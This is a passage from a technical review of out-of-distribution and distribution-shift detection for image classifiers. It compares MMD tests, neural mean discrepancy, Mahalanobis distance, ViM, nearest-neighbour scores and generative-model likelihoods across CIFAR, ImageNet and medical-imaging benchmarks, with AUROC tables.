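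On adversarial images, the ordinary permutation test did worse than chance with 3 images, with an AUROC of 0.352. Guille-Escuret and colleagues then tried a version that estimates chance variation from two sets of clean images, without mixing in the new ones. This raised the AUROC to 0.705 with 3 images and from 0.866 to 0.966 with 10. This version needs twice as many clean images, and it loses the permutation test's exact guarantee on false alarms because it doesn't reshuffle the new images.

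All these figures depend on every image in the new set coming from the same shifted distribution, a requirement that Guille-Escuret and colleagues consider impractical in most applications.

### Comparing average activations

*Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes an even simpler comparison, which uses the classifier that the user already has. A convolutional network computes each of its features, called channels, at many positions in an image. For channel c, the neural mean discrepancy is

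NMD_c = (average of c over the new batch) − (average of c over the training data),

where both averages run over images and positions. The simplest score is the average size of these differences over all channels. It is closely related to MMD. If m(x) is the list of an image's channel averages, then the MMD with the kernel m(x) · m(y) is the length of the vector of all the NMD_c.

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel during training and keep a running average of its values. For these networks, the method uses the stored averages as its training averages, so it doesn't have to go through the training images again.

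With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, this score separated batches of four CIFAR-10 images from batches of four SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.999. Such small batches may suffice partly because each image contributes many positions to the average. SVHN is also a far-OOD set for CIFAR-10, and the first five layers were enough for the best result on it. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10, adding deeper layers kept improving detection. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, so this pattern suggests that low-level differences separate SVHN from CIFAR-10, while detecting CIFAR-100 requires features that better reflect what the images show.

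The method also works on single images if a small classifier learns which channels matter. With this classifier, it reached an AUROC of 0.954 on CIFAR-100, but the classifier had trained on CIFAR-100 examples, so a user who doesn't know what the OOD data will look like cannot count on that result.

### When an untrained network is enough

An untrained ResNet-34 failed to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN in the same study, even in batches of eight. This seems to conflict with other results. Xu and colleagues found that MMD on features from a ResNet-34 with random weights still distinguished GAN images from real ones. In *Failing Loudly*, MMD achieved its best detection rates with an untrained autoencoder.

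Batch size may explain the conflict with Xu and colleagues' results. The type of network can't, because both studies used a ResNet-34. The standard error of an average over 8 images is about 16 times that of an average over 2,000, the set size Xu and colleagues usually used. MMD on the untrained autoencoder's features also missed most shifts in small batches, but four images were enough to detect SVHN with a trained ResNet-34. Training seems to make the difference between SVHN and in-distribution images larger relative to the ordinary variation between images, which matters most when the batch is small.

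The type of shift and the choice of statistic may also matter. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so a random filter's average output may hardly differ between the two datasets. Neural mean discrepancy compares only these average outputs, while MMD with a Gaussian kernel also responds to changes in spread. The small flaws in GAN images may change the outputs of even random filters.

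The untrained network may have failed simply because of how its batch normalisation layers were initialised. Their running averages are normally set to zero before training. If the experiment used these stored values, the network's score did not measure the distance from CIFAR-10 at all. Computing the averages from the training images would rule this out. Until someone does so, the failure is weak evidence against random features, especially for large batches.

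### Windows of ImageNet photographs

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested shift detection on a stream of images, where a detector repeatedly checks a window of the most recent ones. They used ImageNet photographs, windows of 10 to 1,000 images and three pretrained classifiers. They ran both MMD and the KS test on each classifier's softmax outputs and on its embeddings, the features just before the output layer.

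Two of the shifts gave nearly opposite results. One replaced the window with ImageNet-O photographs, and the other zoomed out slightly, to 90%. The table gives the AUROC for separating shifted from unshifted windows with ResNet50.

| Test and representation | ImageNet-O, 10 images | ImageNet-O, 50 images | Zoom, 50 images | Zoom, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, embeddings | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
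| MMD, softmax outputs | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| KS, softmax outputs | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

MMD on embeddings detected the unseen classes with only ten images, while MMD on softmax outputs did no better than chance with the same number. This fits the concern that a classifier may confidently assign images from an unseen class to a familiar one, even though their embeddings can differ from those of any known class.

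MMD on either representation failed to detect the zoom reliably. The AUROC of 0.18 is odd, because a shift cannot lower the expected value of the unbiased MMD estimate. These figures are also imprecise, because they come from only 15 random splits of the data. The KS test finds clear evidence of the zoom in a thousand softmax outputs, so MMD fails on those outputs because of the test, not the representation.

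Two choices in the experiment may have weakened MMD's results. MMD used at most 1,000 reference images because of the computation it requires, while the other tests could use 49,000. The stated kernel also divides the squared distance by the median of the unsquared distances, so its width depends on the scale of the features, as in *Failing Loudly*. The study didn't test MMD on raw pixels, so it doesn't show whether MMD would have detected the zoom sooner on them. The zoom lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, and many users would not want an alarm for it.

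Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own detector uses only the classifier's confidence. It chooses ten confidence thresholds from the reference images and, for each threshold, computes a lower limit on the share of in-distribution images that should exceed it. It raises an alarm if the shares in a new window fall far enough below these limits. With ResNet50 and 50 images, its AUROC averaged 0.95 over all shifts, compared with 0.87 for both the KS test on softmax outputs and MMD on embeddings.

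The detector stores only the thresholds and limits, so its running time doesn't depend on the number of reference images. In a simulated run with a million reference images, it took less than a thousandth of a second per window, while the KS test took 95 seconds. However, the detector would miss a shift that leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged or raises it.

### Adversarial inputs

Adversarial images show most clearly why some researchers moved MMD tests from pixels to features. Suppose an attack may change each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the whole change has a length of at most 0.87. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated images are typically about 20 apart. A change in a direction unrelated to the difference between them adds at most 0.76 to a squared distance of roughly 384, or 0.2%.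 This barely changes the value of a Gaussian kernel on pixels whose bandwidth is set by the median heuristic. But the attack is designed to change the classifier's decision, so it must change the features that determine that decision.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested batches of adversarial images against clean ones on the penultimate features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They made the adversarial images with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the pixels in many small steps, with the same limit of 4/255. An earlier MMD test designed for such features had a power of 0.292 with 10 images and 0.832 with 50. The best of three tests that combine several kernels reached 0.752 with 10 images.

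Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD misses much of the evidence because adversarial images often change the spread of the features more than their average position. They measure spread by

V = 1 − E k(X, X′),

where k is a Gaussian kernel on the features and X and X′ are independent images from the same set. They then compare V between the two sets. This single comparison had a power of 1.000 with only 10 adversarial images. MMD with a Gaussian kernel can also detect a change in spread, but it may need more images to do so.

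The comparison of spreads is easier to evade. Its power with 10 images fell from 1.000 to 0.186 when Zhou and colleagues adapted the attack to keep the spread normal. Their full method adds a second statistic, which measures how much an image's features vary when small random noise is added to its pixels. The combination kept a power of 0.818 against an attack adapted to evade both.

Attackers can also hide a few adversarial images among clean ones. In batches of 50, the earlier MMD test had a power of 0.828 when every image was adversarial. Its power fell to 0.344 when 40% were clean and to 0.052, no better than the false alarm rate, when 80% were clean. With 80% clean images, the comparison of spreads still had a power of 0.778, and the full method had a power of 0.350.

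A positive result from any of these tests doesn't prove that an attack took place. Zhou and colleagues point out that a harmless shift can also trigger the test if it changes the same properties of the features.

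## Experiments on single inputs: scores from raw pixels

Single-input MMD with a Gaussian kernel ranks images exactly as a kernel density estimate of the same width does, so experiments with kernel density estimates on raw pixels also show how well MMD works on them. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues ran such an experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018). They treated one class at a time as in-distribution and the other nine as OOD, and fitted each detector to the in-distribution class's training images.

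### Density estimates and one-class support vector machines

Ruff and colleagues compared the density estimate with a one-class support vector machine (SVM). This method computes

f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x)

over the training images x_i and flags x if f(x) is low. The weights α_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Training chooses them so that a flat boundary in the kernel's vector space separates the training images from the origin by the widest margin. A setting ν limits the share of training images that may fall outside the boundary, and no weight may exceed 1/(νn) for n images. At ν = 1 every weight equals 1/n, and the score is a density estimate again. Ruff and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.1, which allow the weight to concentrate on images at or beyond the boundary.

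The paper's own method, Deep SVDD, trains a small network to map all images of the class close to one fixed point. An image's OOD score is the squared distance between the network's output and that point. The table gives the AUROC for each class, with averages in the last row.

| MNIST digit | Density | SVM | Deep SVDD | CIFAR-10 class | Density | SVM | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
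| 0 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.980 | Airplane | 0.612 | 0.616 | 0.617 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.997 | Automobile | 0.640 | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| 2 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.917 | Bird | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.881 | 0.919 | Cat | 0.564 | 0.559 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.879 | 0.949 | 0.949 | Deer | 0.662 | 0.660 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.885 | Dog | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.657 |
| 6 | 0.876 | 0.965 | 0.983 | Frog | 0.749 | 0.747 | 0.677 |
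| 7 | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.946 | Horse | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.673 |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.889 | 0.939 | Ship | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| 9 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.965 | Truck | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.731 |
| Average | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.948 | Average | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

The pixel scores worked well on digits but poorly on photographs, and did no better than chance on birds. But Deep SVDD did no better than the pixel scores on average for CIFAR-10, so learning features from 5,000 images of a single class did not help by itself.

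The pixel scores did best relative to the networks on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues note that truck photographs mostly divide into street and sky, and that deer and frog photographs have similar colours overall. A pixel score can therefore distinguish a class by its usual layout or background.

They normalised the contrast of every image, and for the density estimate and the SVM they kept only the principal components that hold 95% of the variance, so the inputs were not entirely raw. They chose the SVM's kernel width using a tenth of the test images, including OOD ones, but chose the density estimate's width using only ID images. This difference may explain part of the SVM's lead on MNIST.

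*Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) later obtained much better results from the same two scores by applying them to features from contrastive learning. With these features, the density estimate reached 0.888 for airplanes, 0.975 for automobiles and 0.877 for birds, and the SVM matched it on all three. On one of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, though, the density estimate reached only 0.598 with contrastive features, but 0.870 with features from a network trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated.

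### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score uses only the training images closest to the new one. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, computed

d(y) = (1/k) Σ_i ‖f(y) − f(x_i)‖²,

where the sum runs over the k training images nearest to y, and f(x) is the feature vector from a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. Two neighbours usually worked best. They state that the method does poorly on raw pixels but give no AUROC for that case, so their closest measured comparison is with a one-class SVM on pixels:

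| ID classes from | SVM on pixels | Nearest neighbours on features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 0.626 | 0.893 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.928 | 0.944 |

FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, centred on a plain background. The pixel score does nearly as well on them as the learned features, and it also does well on digits. The comparison changes both the score and the representation, but the results with contrastive features suggest that the representation accounts for most of the gap on photographs.

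Pretraining may inflate the features' AUROC on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet also contains many animals and vehicles. The features still worked on images unlike ImageNet's, with AUROCs of 0.922 on aerial photographs and 0.829 on microscope images of white blood cells. Detection was harder when the ID set was more varied. When Bergman and colleagues treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the remaining one as OOD, the AUROC averaged only 0.717.

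Tables differ in that no general pretrained network exists for them. Bergman and colleagues consider nearest neighbours on the raw columns a very strong baseline for tables, citing *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019). However, the units of the columns matter. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) applies a one-class SVM to thyroid records with six measurements each. Putting the measurements on similar scales raised the validation AUROC from 0.839 to 0.986, and the final test AUROC was 0.992.

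### Which corruptions pixel distances detect

The average squared distance between an image x and the training images is ‖x − μ‖² + v, where μ is the average training image and v is the total variance of the training set. With a wide kernel, single-input MMD therefore ranks images roughly by their distance from μ. Noise increases this distance, but blur and low contrast usually reduce it, which makes an image look more normal.

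The noise has to be strong, though. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every pair of pixel values has a correlation of 0.3. The squared distance of a CIFAR-10 photograph from the average image then averages about 192, with a standard deviation of about 82 across photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds only 31 to this distance, compared with 192 for a standard deviation of 0.25.

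*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* tests these scores on MNIST-C, a set of MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption. The table compares three detectors on eight of the corruptions. The second detector fits a single normal distribution to the pixels, and the third is a deep one-class network.

| Corruption | Density estimate | Normal distribution | Deep one-class network |
|---|---|---|---|
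| Brightness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.137 |
| Stripes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Impulse noise | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Fog | 0.621 | 1.000 | 0.174 |
| Shot noise | 0.416 | 0.949 | 0.515 |
| Motion blur | 0.081 | 0.381 | 0.707 |
| Glass blur | 0.080 | 0.795 | 0.311 |
| Change of scale | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.798 |

The density estimate detects brighter images and inverted stripes perfectly because both change many background pixels that are black in nearly every training image. But it scores blurred digits as more normal than clean ones. Reversing the score would detect the blur but miss the noise, and a user doesn't know in advance which corruption will occur.

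The normal distribution detects shot noise and fog far better than the density estimate does from the same pixels, probably because it measures each change relative to how much the training images vary in that direction. A small change in a pixel that is almost always black therefore counts heavily. The pixels contain plenty of evidence of shot noise, so the density estimate fails to detect it because of the distance it uses. The deep network fails badly on brightness and fog, which both pixel scores detect at least to some extent.

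The same review also uses MVTec-AD, which contains 15 sets of industrial photographs with real manufacturing defects. The density estimate has an average AUROC of 0.636 over the sets, and the deep network 0.879. Wood is an exception, with 0.947 for the density estimate and 0.916 for the network. But when the reviewers traced which pixels drove the density score on wood, these were mainly the grain and not the stains or holes. The grain happened to differ between sound and defective pieces in the test set. A kernel that blurred out the grain responded more to the defects, and the AUROC fell to 0.87.

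### Generative models and house numbers

Deep generative models can estimate image density more flexibly than kernels can. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested three kinds. Glow, a normalising flow, converts an image to random noise through reversible steps and computes the image's density exactly. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) rebuilds images from a compressed code.

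Likelihoods here are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher density. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigned 3.464 bits to CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.389 to SVHN house numbers. Over 3,072 pixel values, this difference makes the density of a typical house number about 2^3,300 times higher than that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Images of a single flat colour received 0.589 bits.

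PixelCNN and the VAE also gave SVHN higher likelihoods, and all three models did the same for MNIST digits after training on FashionMNIST. The effect depends on which dataset is used for training, as a Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found the same pattern with continuous normalising flows, a newer kind of model. They also tested corrections for image complexity and for typicality. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, reduced here to 32 by 32 pixels.

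| ID set | OOD set | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 |

### Why the likelihoods mislead

**Low variance.** Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the smaller spread of SVHN's pixel values. If P and Q have the same mean, an approximation around that mean gives

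E_Q log p − E_P log p ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)],

where p is the model's density, H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p, and Σ_P and Σ_Q are the two covariance matrices. Where log p curves downwards, a Q with less variance gets a higher average likelihood. Summed over all positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, against 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. For a restricted version of Glow, these figures predict a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the trained weights are.

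Making images greyer also raised their likelihood, and a model trained on ImageNet gave the highest likelihood to SVHN, the dataset with the least variance. Both observations fit this explanation, but the approximation is crude, and the guarantee about the sign doesn't cover the ordinary version of Glow.

These variances also help predict how single-input MMD with a wide kernel would perform on this pair. The average squared distance from the CIFAR-10 average image is 189 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 156 + ‖δ‖² for SVHN images, where δ is the difference between the two average images. SVHN images therefore score as more normal on average if ‖δ‖² is below 33. Nalisnick and colleagues report that no value of the average image differs by as much as 38 levels out of 256. This guarantees only that ‖δ‖² is below 68, so failure is plausible but not certain.

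**Image complexity.** Serrà and colleagues observed that images which compress well tend to get high likelihoods. Zhang and Wischik describe their correction, which uses the score

S(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x),

where L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits. An image is suspicious if S(x) is low. This amounts to comparing p(x) with a second distribution proportional to 2^(−L(x)), which stands in for the unknown OOD density. Other researchers use a model of altered training images, or a model that sees only small patches, for the same purpose.

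Bomatter and colleagues likewise found that simple images with flat backgrounds received the highest likelihoods. In their tests, the correction made the CIFAR-10 model much better at detecting SVHN, but it made detection worse in all four comparisons where the model had trained on SVHN or CelebA. The greying experiment can't separate complexity from variance, because greying an image reduces its variance and usually also makes it easier to compress.

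A typicality score measures how close an image's log-likelihood is to the average for the training data, and flags values that are too high as well as too low. High values can be suspicious because a region of high density can hold almost no samples. A model trained on CIFAR-10 may never generate images that look like SVHN, even though it gives them high likelihood. On single images, the typicality score raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790. It did worse than chance for CelebA against CIFAR-10, because the likelihoods of the CelebA portraits cluster within the wide range of CIFAR-10 likelihoods. It also flagged very simple CIFAR-10 photographs as the most unusual images.

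**Estimation error.** Bomatter and colleagues report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute the typicality account and attribute the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. House numbers are practically absent from CIFAR-10, so a model that had learned the true distribution could give them a very low density. If this explanation is right, many models share the error. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models and got nearly the same result. Bomatter and colleagues used disagreement among five newer models as an additional sign that an image was OOD, but the models disagreed about as much on ID images as on OOD ones, and the AUROC for SVHN was only 0.332.

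The explanations can all be partly true. A model may overestimate the density of smooth, low-variance images, and those images may occupy so little volume that the model never generates one.

### The typicality test on batches

Typicality works better on batches, because averaging reduces the ordinary variation between images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test a batch of M images in three steps:

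1. Compute the average of −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw many batches of M held-out ID images, measure how far each batch's average lies from the training average, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences.
3. Flag a new batch if its difference exceeds the threshold.

The difference in the last step is the MMD with the kernel log p(x) · log p(y), so it cannot detect a shift that leaves the average log-likelihood unchanged.

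They compared it with an MMD test that uses a Fisher kernel, which treats two images as similar if they would change the generative model's weights in similar ways. Both tests therefore depend on a trained model, and neither measures MMD with a plain pixel kernel. The table gives the share of OOD batches detected by models trained on FashionMNIST. NotMNIST contains letters in many fonts.

| Model and test | MNIST, 10 images | MNIST, 25 images | NotMNIST, 10 images | NotMNIST, 25 images |
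|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, typicality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Glow, MMD | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, typicality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PixelCNN, MMD | 0.27 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAE, typicality | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAE, MMD | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Typicality detected MNIST with fewer images, but with PixelCNN it missed NotMNIST completely. PixelCNN's likelihoods for the letters and the clothing overlap almost perfectly, so larger batches would not help much. The Fisher kernel uses more information than the likelihood alone, and it detected NotMNIST with ten images. Its false alarm rate was 1% to 6% for batches of 10 or 25, compared with 1% to 5% for typicality.

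With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test detected 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones. It detected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. Nalisnick and colleagues did not run MMD on these photographs because they found it required too much computation for an online system.

### Noise, blur and newer scores

Pixel likelihoods detect noise in single images very well. Bomatter and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions to the test photographs. For all four kinds of noise, the likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00. Neighbouring pixels in a natural photograph usually have similar values, and a generative model learns this pattern. Noise makes every value harder to predict, so it lowers the likelihood even when it barely changes the image's distance from the average.

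Blur and reduced contrast have the opposite effect. The likelihood scored 0.20 on Gaussian blur, 0.26 on motion blur and 0.19 on reduced contrast. Typicality scored higher on Gaussian blur (0.68) and reduced contrast (0.69), but stayed near chance on fog and JPEG compression.

Bomatter and colleagues' own method, SITN, uses the flow to convert each image back to noise rather than to compute a likelihood. For an ID image, the 3,072 noise values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN tests whether they follow that distribution and whether they form regular patterns, then uses the stronger deviation as its score. For the CIFAR-10 model, it reached an AUROC of 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA, and it averaged 0.85 over the corruptions, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood. It did slightly worse than the likelihood on most kinds of noise, and it wrongly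 flagged some CIFAR-10 photographs with large flat backgrounds.

Image preparation can also create a difference that is easy to detect with pixel scores. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment by Heng and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CelebA as the OOD set. Enlarging the lower-resolution images to match the others blurred them and gave an AUROC of 0.999. Shrinking the higher-resolution images instead gave an AUROC of 0.502.

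## Experiments on single inputs: scores from learned features

Most detectors that use learned features compute a score from the penultimate-layer features e(x) of a trained classifier, without retraining it. The simplest measure distance, as the pixel scores do, but between feature vectors instead of pixels.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the nearest class, relative to how much the training features normally vary in that direction. The method assumes, as *ReMaD* (2026) explains, that training has gathered each class into its own cluster. It has three steps:

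1. Average the features of the training images in each class c. Call this average μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training image's features the average of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
3. For a new image, compute the squared distance to every class and keep the smallest:

M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Suppose there is one class and two uncorrelated features, with variances 1 and 0.01. A point one unit from the mean in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of √(1²/1) = 1. A point one unit away in the second direction has a distance of √(1²/0.01) = 10, because training images rarely lie more than 0.2 units from the mean in that direction. The Euclidean distance is 1 for both points. M(x) is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, so it is 1 for the first point and 100 for the second, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.

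The theoretical reason for sharing a covariance matrix is that if each class follows a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a classifier's softmax layer computes. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, found that real features need not fit this assumption. They trained a small network on four MNIST digits, with only three penultimate features so that they could plot them, and the classes had visibly different shapes. A separate covariance matrix for each class would account for these differences, but each matrix would be estimated from fewer images.

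Features may also vary in only a few of the directions in their space. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ndiour and colleagues found that the 512 features of the outermost layer they examined varied in only 85 independent directions, and 29 directions accounted for 99.5% of the variance. The matrix Σ then has no inverse. A common remedy is to measure distance only within the directions that the training features occupy, but this ignores the other directions, in which an OOD image may differ from the training data.

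### Nearest neighbours and ViM

A nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun and colleagues scale each feature vector to length 1, giving z(x) = e(x)/‖e(x)‖, and use the distance from z(x) to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images. The disadvantage is that the training features must be stored and each new image compared with them. For ImageNet and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, this means storing about 2.5 billion numbers, while the Mahalanobis distance needs only about 6 million for the class averages and the covariance matrix.

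ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses the directions in which training features hardly vary. Let r(x) be the length of the part of the centred features that lies in those directions. The Residual detector uses r(x) alone as its score. In the two-feature example, keeping only the second direction gives the two points residuals of 0 and 1. Ndiour and colleagues had proposed nearly the same quantity, as the error in rebuilding a feature vector from its main directions.

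ViM combines r(x) with the classifier's logits l_c, the class scores before the softmax. It treats αr(x) as the logit of one extra, "virtual" class and computes that class's probability:

ViM(x) = exp(αr(x)) / [exp(αr(x)) + Σ_c exp(l_c)].

The constant α scales the virtual logit so that its average over the training images matches that of the highest real logit. If the real logits are 10, 2 and 1, a virtual logit of 8 gives a score of 0.12, and one of 12 gives 0.88. An image therefore looks OOD if its features have an unusual component, if its real logits are all low, or both.

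### Results on ImageNet

Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested Mahalanobis distance and ViM on two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network BiT and a vision transformer (ViT). Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, tested nearest neighbours on several others, including ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-B. The table gives AUROCs on four far-OOD sets, including Places and SUN, which contain photographs of scenes.

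| Network | Detector | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Mahalanobis | 0.858 | 0.731 | 0.781 | 0.973 |
| BiT | ViM | 0.894 | 0.833 | 0.879 | 0.989 |
| ViT | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.863 | 0.891 | 0.942 |
| ViT | ViM | 0.994 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 0.792 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.961 |
| Swin-B | Nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.878 |

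The choice of network affects detection about as much as the choice of detector. On iNaturalist's plants, Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.858 with BiT to 0.996 with ViT, but on Textures it did slightly worse with ViT. A single figure would therefore be a poor summary of feature-based detection.

Near-OOD photographs are harder to detect than far-OOD ones. Hassan and colleagues used OpenOOD's three near-OOD sets for ImageNet, along with five far-OOD sets. With ResNet-50, the average AUROC of nearest neighbours was 0.725 on the near sets and 0.818 on the far sets. With Swin-B, it was 0.772 on the near sets and 0.870 on the far sets. Part of this gap arises because OpenOOD labels ImageNet's near sets by how difficult they are for existing detectors.

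Their own method, DAVIS, changes the features but not the score. Networks such as ResNet-50 average each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer. DAVIS replaces this average, μ, with μ + γσ, where σ is the standard deviation over positions and γ is a constant. This change raised the nearest-neighbour results on Swin-B to 0.822 on the near sets and 0.916 on the far sets. On ResNet-50, combining DAVIS with SCALE, a method that rescales the features and scores the resulting logits, gave the best result on the far sets, 0.950. SCALE alone reached 0.947, far above nearest neighbours.

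On ResNet-50, scores from logits don't always outperform scores from features. On ImageNet-O, one of the near sets, the highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.286, meaning that the classifier was usually more confident about the OOD photographs than about in-distribution ones. A nearest-neighbour score on the same network's features reached 0.812.

Researchers still disagree about the value of Mahalanobis distance. Hassan and colleagues left it out of their comparison because inverting the covariance matrix took a lot of computation and the gains were inconsistent. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term to the nearest-class distance for how much the distances to the different classes vary, and reports that this gave the best results of all the methods it tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under OpenOOD's protocol. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also favours Mahalanobis distance, computed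 at several scales.

### Results on medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, extended OpenOOD's code to medical images and compared 24 detectors. They trained classifiers on three kinds of images:

- Microscope images of tissue, in which the classifier looks for dividing cells. The near-OOD images show other cancers, some from dogs, and the far-OOD images show cervical and breast cells with different stains.
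- Video frames from gallbladder surgery, in which it identifies the instrument. The near-OOD frames show other instruments or operations, and the far-OOD images show bowel polyps and cataract surgery.
- Brain scans, which it sorts into healthy and Alzheimer's. The near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours or come from computed tomography, and the far-OOD scans show the heart and abdomen.

Each benchmark also has covariate shifts, caused by a different scanner or scan setting, or by surgical smoke. OpenOOD classifies such images as in-distribution, but Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a hospital may need to detect them. The table gives AUROCs and lists the covariate shifts as "Appearance".

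| Images | Shift | Mahalanobis, many layers | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Highest softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Appearance | 0.992 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.534 |
| Tissue | Near | 0.918 | 0.632 | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.559 |
| Tissue | Far | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.848 | 0.809 |
| Surgery | Appearance | 0.651 | 0.560 | 0.341 | 0.724 | 0.320 |
| Surgery | Near | 0.971 | 0.765 | 0.554 | 0.811 | 0.502 |
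| Surgery | Far | 0.985 | 0.515 | 0.378 | 0.553 | 0.325 |
| Brain | Appearance | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.370 |
| Brain | Near | 0.995 | 0.962 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.535 |
| Brain | Far | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.785 |

The multi-layer version computes a Mahalanobis distance at every intermediate layer and learns the layer weights from validation data that include OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the warning. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and most of the near-OOD sets also come from different equipment. The method did much worse on tissue from another cancer but the same species, scanner and institution, so it seems to have detected the equipment more than the disease.

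The penultimate features did badly on tissue from a different scanner, and nearest neighbours did worse than chance on the far-OOD surgical images. The training data include a class of frames without instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the classifier was more confident when it put polyp images in this class than when it put in-distribution frames there, and the polyp images' features are probably close to that class too. The classifier also labelled many images of robotic instruments from another operation "grasper", with an average probability of 94%, compared with 79% for in-distribution frames given the same label.

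Methods that used features generally did better on medical images, while methods that used logits did better on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their features form tighter clusters, but they did not test this.

None of these comparisons includes MMD on raw pixels. All 24 detectors in OpenMIBOOD use a trained classifier's features or outputs, as do those tested by Rakotoarivony and by Hassan and colleagues. The studies therefore show which of these detectors work best, but not how much any of them improves on a pixel distance.

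### Does a smaller pixel MMD make detection harder?

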